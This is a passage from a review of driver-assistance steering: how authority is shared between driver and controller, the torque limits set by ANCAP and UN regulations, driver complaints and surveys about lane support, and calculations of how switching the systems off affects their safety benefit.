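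This design models the driver with equations that include a reaction delay, a muscle delay and a driving-style number from 1 (conservative) to 9 (aggressive). In tests that connected real hardware to the simulation, the system reduced the largest overshoot in a lane change by 99% for aggressive and conservative drivers and by 86% for moderate ones, compared with manual driving. These figures mainly show how well the controller handles a driver whose goals it has been given. A real driver who hasn't seen the obstacle has different goals from the ones the controller assumes.

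### The point of no return

Fuzzy rules depend on a designer's judgement of what is dangerous. In *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sought a firmer basis in reachability analysis, which identifies situations in which no steering or braking could prevent a collision. Far from those situations, the driver can still avoid a collision without help, so the system has no reason to interfere.

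The boundary was estimated from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres that four drivers made in a real car. Each combination of position, speed and heading gets a value V, which is negative while an escape still exists and approaches zero as the chance to escape runs out. The driver's current steering and pedal action gets a value Q on the same scale. Q equals V if the action is the best one possible, and is closer to zero otherwise.

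Two scores between 0 and 1 follow from these values. The ability score falls as V approaches zero, because the driver has less room to escape. The insight score depends on the ratio Q/V, so it is high when the driver is doing nearly the right thing. The system's weight is then

weight = (1 − ability) × (1 − insight)

with a minimum that keeps the system slightly involved. The car steers by the weighted sum of the system's command and the driver's, which requires decoupled steering.

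The formula multiplies two terms, so the system takes a large share only if both scores are low. For illustration, a driver close to the boundary (ability 0.3) who is steering well (insight 0.9) leaves the system a weight of 0.07. If that driver looks at a phone and insight falls to 0.2, the weight rises to 0.56. If the distracted driver's ability is 0.9 instead, the weight is only 0.08, because there is still plenty of time.

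Zhao and colleagues trained the system with a simulated driver. When that driver barely reacted to the obstacle, the system avoided a collision in 93.4% of runs, compared with 83.7% and 89.2% for two other learning methods. When the simulated driver reacted well, all three methods succeeded every time. The researchers then tested the system in a real car travelling at 45 km/h towards an obstacle, which it detected 15 m ahead, 1.2 seconds away. In the hardest version, with two drivers, the system prevented both collisions, while the car scraped the obstacle once under the comparison method. Two drivers are too few to show that one method is safer, and the study reports no ratings.

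The insight score could also make the steering hard to predict. Zhao and colleagues point out that it becomes more sensitive to the driver's actions as the car gets closer to the obstacle. Suppose an imperfect steering movement makes Q worse than V by 2 units. If V is −20, then Q is −18 and the ratio is 0.9, which counts as good steering. If V is −2, then Q is 0 and so is the ratio. A small error that didn't reduce the driver's authority a moment earlier can now shift much of it to the system, and the car will respond differently to the next turn of the wheel.

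The calculation also relies on the detected obstacle being real. If the system detects one that isn't there, a driver who sensibly keeps going straight gets a low insight score, and the system's weight grows as the car approaches the supposed obstacle. With decoupled steering, the driver then has to turn the wheel further to counter the system's command, because pushing harder on it doesn't help.

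## Steering help in cars on sale

Some car owners switch off their steering help. Drivers in the simulator studies rated steering help but never had to decide whether to keep it.

ANCAP, which awards safety stars to new cars in Australia and New Zealand, has encouraged manufacturers since 2018 to fit lane support systems, which warn a driver who is leaving the lane or steer the car back. As more cars came with these systems, ANCAP received more complaints, which it investigated with its European counterpart, Euro NCAP. Deylen, Terrell and colleagues, in *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems* (2026), report that drivers felt the steering had put them in danger, that the car was "taking over", or that it reacted too strongly for the situation. One driver complained that the car would "actively try to drive you into obstacles". Many drivers said they had switched the system off.

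### What the disliked cars had in common

Deylen and colleagues compared these complaints with measurements from 655 track tests between 2019 and 2024. They report testing 28 vehicles in the text but list 27 in their table. In the main tests, the car drifted sideways towards the edge of the road or a painted line at 0.2 to 0.6 m/s. At 0.6 m/s, a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane reaches the line in 1.5 seconds. Four measurable traits distinguished cars that drew complaints.

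The first was a large, fast movement of the steering wheel. Three cars with known complaints, from MG, BYD and Chery, turned the wheel further and faster than a Lexus NX, the good example. Size and speed mattered mainly in combination, since drivers rarely objected to a small, quick movement, which some manufacturers use as a warning, or to a large, slow one, which leaves them feeling in control.

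Strong acceleration was another trait. Four of the listed cars steered by braking the wheels on one side, and they jolted their occupants more than cars that turned the steering wheel. This braking also slows the car, so the driver has to accelerate again. Acceleration was a poorer guide when Deylen and colleagues compared different types of vehicle, because people in a sports car expect stronger acceleration than people in a van.

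A steering robot held the car on a path across the line while sensors recorded the torque needed to override the system. Some of the disliked cars needed more than 3.5 N·m, the limit in ANCAP's star ratings. ANCAP chose that limit after surveying European manufacturers, because drivers could easily overcome it and carmakers could achieve it. It equals a force of about 18 N at the rim of a wheel with a 0.19 m radius.

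The last trait was how the car moved after the correction. Some systems prevented the lane departure but left the wheel turned, so the car headed for the opposite line, often moving sideways faster than the same system could have handled at that line. Other systems straightened the car gradually, or moved it away from the line before straightening it. On a two-way road, a car that is steered back from the road edge and not straightened heads toward oncoming traffic, which may explain why drivers felt the system had endangered them.

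One car also repeatedly made an unexpected second correction during the tests, a false alarm that ANCAP traced to construction seams in the tarmac. The tests couldn't settle another common complaint, that systems interfere on narrow, winding roads. People drove each car through an S-bend at 100 km/h at least ten times, but the researchers couldn't separate the system's small contribution from the driver's own steering.

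The four traits are plausible, and drivers in the lane-keeping experiments also disliked abrupt steering. But Deylen and colleagues did not survey the owners of the cars they tested. They knew which cars had a bad reputation and looked for differences in the measurements, but did not report how strongly each trait was related to complaints. A popular car can also attract more complaints because more people drive it.

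A system that drivers dislike can still earn points in ANCAP's road-edge test, because the test passes or fails a car according to how far it goes over the edge. A system that jerks the wheel can pass as easily as one that steers smoothly, if both keep the car on the road and stay within the torque limit. ANCAP wants to use the new measurements to identify and discourage systems that drivers are likely to switch off.

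### Predicting a rating from a measurement

A tester needs to know which measurements predict what drivers feel. In *Investigation of the Suitability of a Static Driving Simulator* (2024), Wei, Becker and colleagues asked 33 drivers, 16 of them professionals in related fields, to rate four versions of a system that steers only near the lane line. Each person drove every version on simulated copies of a German motorway and a federal road. They scored twelve aspects of the steering, and for many of these they also said how it differed from their ideal, for example whether it was too light or too heavy.

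Both groups could reliably tell the versions apart on only three of the twelve aspects: the overall strength of the steering, how hard it was to override at the lane line, and how vigorously it brought the car back. Drivers did not agree on which version worked most harmoniously with them. Only the professionals could distinguish the versions on broader qualities such as perceived safety, and only on the motorway. Ordinary drivers can evidently feel how strong a system is on a short drive, but that may tell a manufacturer little about whether they will like it.

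Wei and colleagues then drove each version through fixed manoeuvres and looked for measurements that matched the ratings. For the way the car came back into its lane, they found

rating = 22.08 − 4.61 × torque

The torque is the steering-wheel torque, in N·m, as the middle of the car crosses the line. A rating of 10 is ideal, and higher ratings mean the return felt too weak. The ideal torque is therefore (22.08 − 10) / 4.61, or 2.62 N·m. At 2 N·m the rating would be 12.9, meaning the return would feel noticeably too weak.

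The torque at the line did not predict how strong the steering felt overall. A system felt stronger and harder to override when its torque dropped more quickly after drivers pushed through it. By this measure, all four versions were weaker than drivers wanted. Someone tuning a system by its peak torque alone could easily misjudge how strong it feels.

These formulas are uncertain because each is based on only four versions. Wei and colleagues tested 77 plausible pairings of a rating with a measurement and found ten strong matches. Their threshold for significance was 10%, so about eight matches could have arisen by chance if the pairings were independent. The ten matches remained when they shifted the average ratings slightly, but that check doesn't correct for the number of pairings tested. Still, 2.62 N·m is close to the 2.32 N·m that Park and colleagues calculated for lane keeping from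 a different experiment, and both are below ANCAP's limit.

### How hard the law lets a wheel pull

The law allows much stronger steering than the ratings do. Under *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), a driver must be able to override emergency steering with a force of no more than 50 N. That force produces a torque of 9.5 N·m on a steering wheel with a radius of 0.19 m and 8 N·m on one with a radius of 0.16 m.

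| Torque | N·m | Force at the rim of a 0.19 m wheel (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping torque preferred in Park and colleagues' model | 2.3 | 12 |
| Ideal torque at the lane line (Wei and colleagues) | 2.6 | 14 |
| ANCAP's limit for overriding lane support | 3.5 | 18 |
| Medium help in the motorcycle study | 6.0 | 32 |
| UN limit for overriding emergency steering | 9.5 | 50 |
| Strong help in the motorcycle study | 12.0 | 63 |

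The medium setting in the motorcycle study would be legal on such a wheel, but the strong setting would not, because a driver could override 12 N·m with 50 N only if the wheel had a radius of at least 0.24 m, which is large for a car.

On a plain reading, the 50 N limit also rules out the decoupled swerve on the German test track, since no force on the wheel could have overridden it in the first half second. Steer-by-wire cars have the hardware to override a driver's steering, but the limit would prevent manufacturers from using it for such a swerve. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists several proposals from 2026 to amend Regulation 79, and none of its summaries mentions a change to the limit.

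The regulation also forbids an emergency swerve from taking the car off the road or across a lane marking, except to steer back a car that is already drifting or changing lanes. If there is no marking on one side, the system may intervene only once and move the car no more than 0.75 m in that direction. The system must give the driver a warning light and either a sound or a signal they can feel, no later than when the steering begins.

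A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane can therefore move at most 90 cm to either side. That would help with a motorcycle that takes up part of the lane, but it would not be enough for the German simulator experiment, where cars had to move at least 1.85 m to avoid the vehicle, or for the Michigan one, where the system steered into the opposite lane around a stationary obstacle. Much of the research on emergency steering has tested swerves that this rule would forbid in cars on sale.

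The rule about lane markings also protects people from false swerves, and the force limit protects them only partly. In Hesse and colleagues' experiment, the pull was just above the legal limit, and most drivers still failed to control the false swerve, perhaps because they reacted too late.

The newer UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that continuously centre the car in its lane while also controlling its speed. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the same 50 N limit for them and gives priority to the driver's steering. It also lets a system stay active while the driver makes small corrections, for example to avoid a pothole. Manufacturers differ on whether their systems do so.

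### Lane centring that lets the driver steer

Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keep lane centring on while the driver moves the car within its lane. The versions of Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise studied in *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) stopped centring as soon as the driver steered. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. The difference between the two pairs of systems is roughly the difference between sharing control and trading it.

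Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners of these cars. The owners watched videos filmed from a car of the same make as their own, with the system switched on. In one, the road was empty. In another, the car overtook a pickup truck whose trailer was very close to the line between the lanes. In the most alarming video, the truck and trailer weaved in and out of their lane before the car overtook them. The owners then said what they would do with the steering and their hands.

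| Make | Lane centring when the driver steers | Would steer to one side past the weaving trailer | Would have no hands on the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Stops | 33% | 9% |
| General Motors | Stops | 33% | 11% |
| Ford | Stays on | 44% | 7% |
| Nissan | Stays on | 41% | 3% |

Mueller and colleagues adjusted for what people said they would do without the system and how often they normally drove hands-free. In the weaving-trailer video, owners of systems that stay on were 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side (95% confidence interval 12% to 46%) and 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel (22% to 67%). On the empty road, the two groups were about equally likely to say they would drive hands-free.

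In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller says drivers may learn not to steer if a system switches itself off whenever they do, because "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again". Drivers had to switch the Tesla system back on by hand. The GM system could resume by itself, but only once the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering.

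Most owners in all four groups thought that their system stayed on while they steered, so many Tesla and GM owners were wrong about their cars. Owners who believed that their system kept helping were also happier with how it reacted. Drivers seem to expect to share the steering with the system, even in cars that don't allow it.

However, only 13% to 18% of drivers in each group preferred to be involved in the steering, while 66% to 76% preferred to let the system handle it. A design that keeps drivers ready to steer may therefore have to require little of them.

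The survey recorded what drivers intended to do and did not observe their driving. People may also have chosen a Ford or a Nissan because they like to steer, and the adjustments can remove only part of that effect. The more important gap for designers is that the survey did not cover how hard the wheel resists. Mueller and colleagues note that some systems stay on but push back so strongly that drivers complain of having to fight them. Some manufacturers now make the resistance start high and drop as the driver keeps turning, but nobody yet knows which torque makes a system feel cooperative.

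### Keeping the system switched on

When European lawmakers made emergency lane keeping compulsory, they took into account that drivers might switch it off. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) explains that unnecessary interventions may prompt drivers to do so, which would lose the safety benefit. Drivers often cross dashed lines on purpose, and cars can't easily detect when they mean to. The regulation therefore requires only a warning at dashed lines, not a steering correction.

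It also makes switching the system off inconvenient. The system comes back on every time the driver starts the car, and turning it off takes at least two deliberate actions, such as choosing a menu option and confirming it. Drivers can silence the warning sound more easily, and doing so may not disable the steering.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a new UN regulation based on the European rules entered into force on 11 January 2026. The same month, Australia proposed amendments that draw on ANCAP's results (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R178*).

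Lane support could prevent many deaths. Deylen and colleagues cite an analysis of Australian crashes from 2013 to 2019, in which unintended lane departures caused 11% of casualty crashes but 55% of deaths. The analysis estimates that lane support could prevent 22% of fatal lane-departure crashes, reducing deaths in light vehicles by 11.9%. According to a government forecast, a compulsory system would save 6,989 lives over 35 years, or about 200 a year.

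These figures are projections from past crashes, not counts of crashes that lane support has prevented. Deylen and colleagues don't say whether the government forecast allows for drivers who switch the system off. If the forecast assumes that everyone leaves it on, and the drivers who switch it off are typical, the system would save about 20 fewer lives a year than forecast for every 10% of drivers who switch it off.

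The complaints to ANCAP can't show how many drivers switch their steering help off, because people who are content with their car rarely write in. Other studies give little evidence either. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, 26 of the 33 drivers never used a system that prevents lane departures. But only eight drivers had one in their own car, so at least 18 of the 26 had no system to switch off.

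Drivers have to turn lane centring on themselves. During screening, Mueller and colleagues excluded 179 people who rarely or never used their system, while 2,982 said they used it at least sometimes, so about 6% hardly used it. This figure is rough, because half of the 2,982 then failed a simple test on reading their car's display, and some of them may not have had the system at all. Many people also choose to pay for lane centring as a convenience, so its users are a poor guide to who will tolerate a compulsory safety system.

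Even without a reliable figure, we can calculate how much switching off would cancel out the benefit of stronger steering. Suppose two cars have emergency steering with limits of 6 and 12 N·m, and that drivers do as well with each as attentive drivers did in the motorcycle study, passing safely in 63% of emergencies at 6 N·m and 72% at 12 N·m. Suppose also that drivers who have switched their system off never pass safely.

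If 90% of drivers keep the medium system on, they pass safely in 0.90 × 63%, or 56.7%, of all emergencies. The strong system, with a safe-pass rate of 72%, matches this if 56.7 / 72, or about 79%, of drivers keep it on. In general, the strong system does better only if it keeps more than 63 / 72, or 87.5%, as many users as the medium one. For distracted drivers, who passed safely in 30% of events with the medium system and 51% with the strong one, the threshold is 30 / 51, or about 59%.

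Drivers without steering help probably pass safely at least some of the time. If they did so as often as drivers with the weakest help, at 3 N·m, switching the system off would reduce their safety less, and the strong system could lose more users before it lost its overall safety advantage.

| Driver | Safe passes at 6 N·m | Safe passes at 12 N·m | Users the strong system must keep, if drivers without help never pass safely | The same, if they do as well as with 3 N·m |
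|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 63% | 72% | 87.5% | 65% |
| Distracted | 30% | 51% | 59% | 58% |

The assumption about unaided drivers matters a great deal for attentive drivers, because 46% of their passes were safe with the weakest help, but hardly matters for distracted drivers, because only 1% of theirs were safe at 3 N·m. The threshold also depends on which outcome is counted. The earlier calculation, which counted only crashes, put it at about 85% for distracted drivers.

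The thresholds are only illustrative, because they come from a simulator that kept repeating the same emergency. The threshold for attentive drivers is particularly uncertain, since the gap between 63% and 72% could easily be due to chance. If the two strengths were equally safe, the strong system would provide less overall safety benefit as soon as slightly fewer drivers used it.

The calculation also assumes that people who switch a system off are typical drivers. The loss of safety is smaller than the table suggests if most of them are attentive drivers who dislike interference, and larger if most are drivers who often drift out of their lane and so feel the corrections most.

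Finally, an owner's decision to switch off steering help may depend less on the strength of a rare emergency swerve than on lane-keeping corrections, which the owner could feel on every trip. If one setting controls both, a driver who turns it off because the car tugs at the wheel beside every dashed line will also lose emergency steering help when a motorcycle pulls out.
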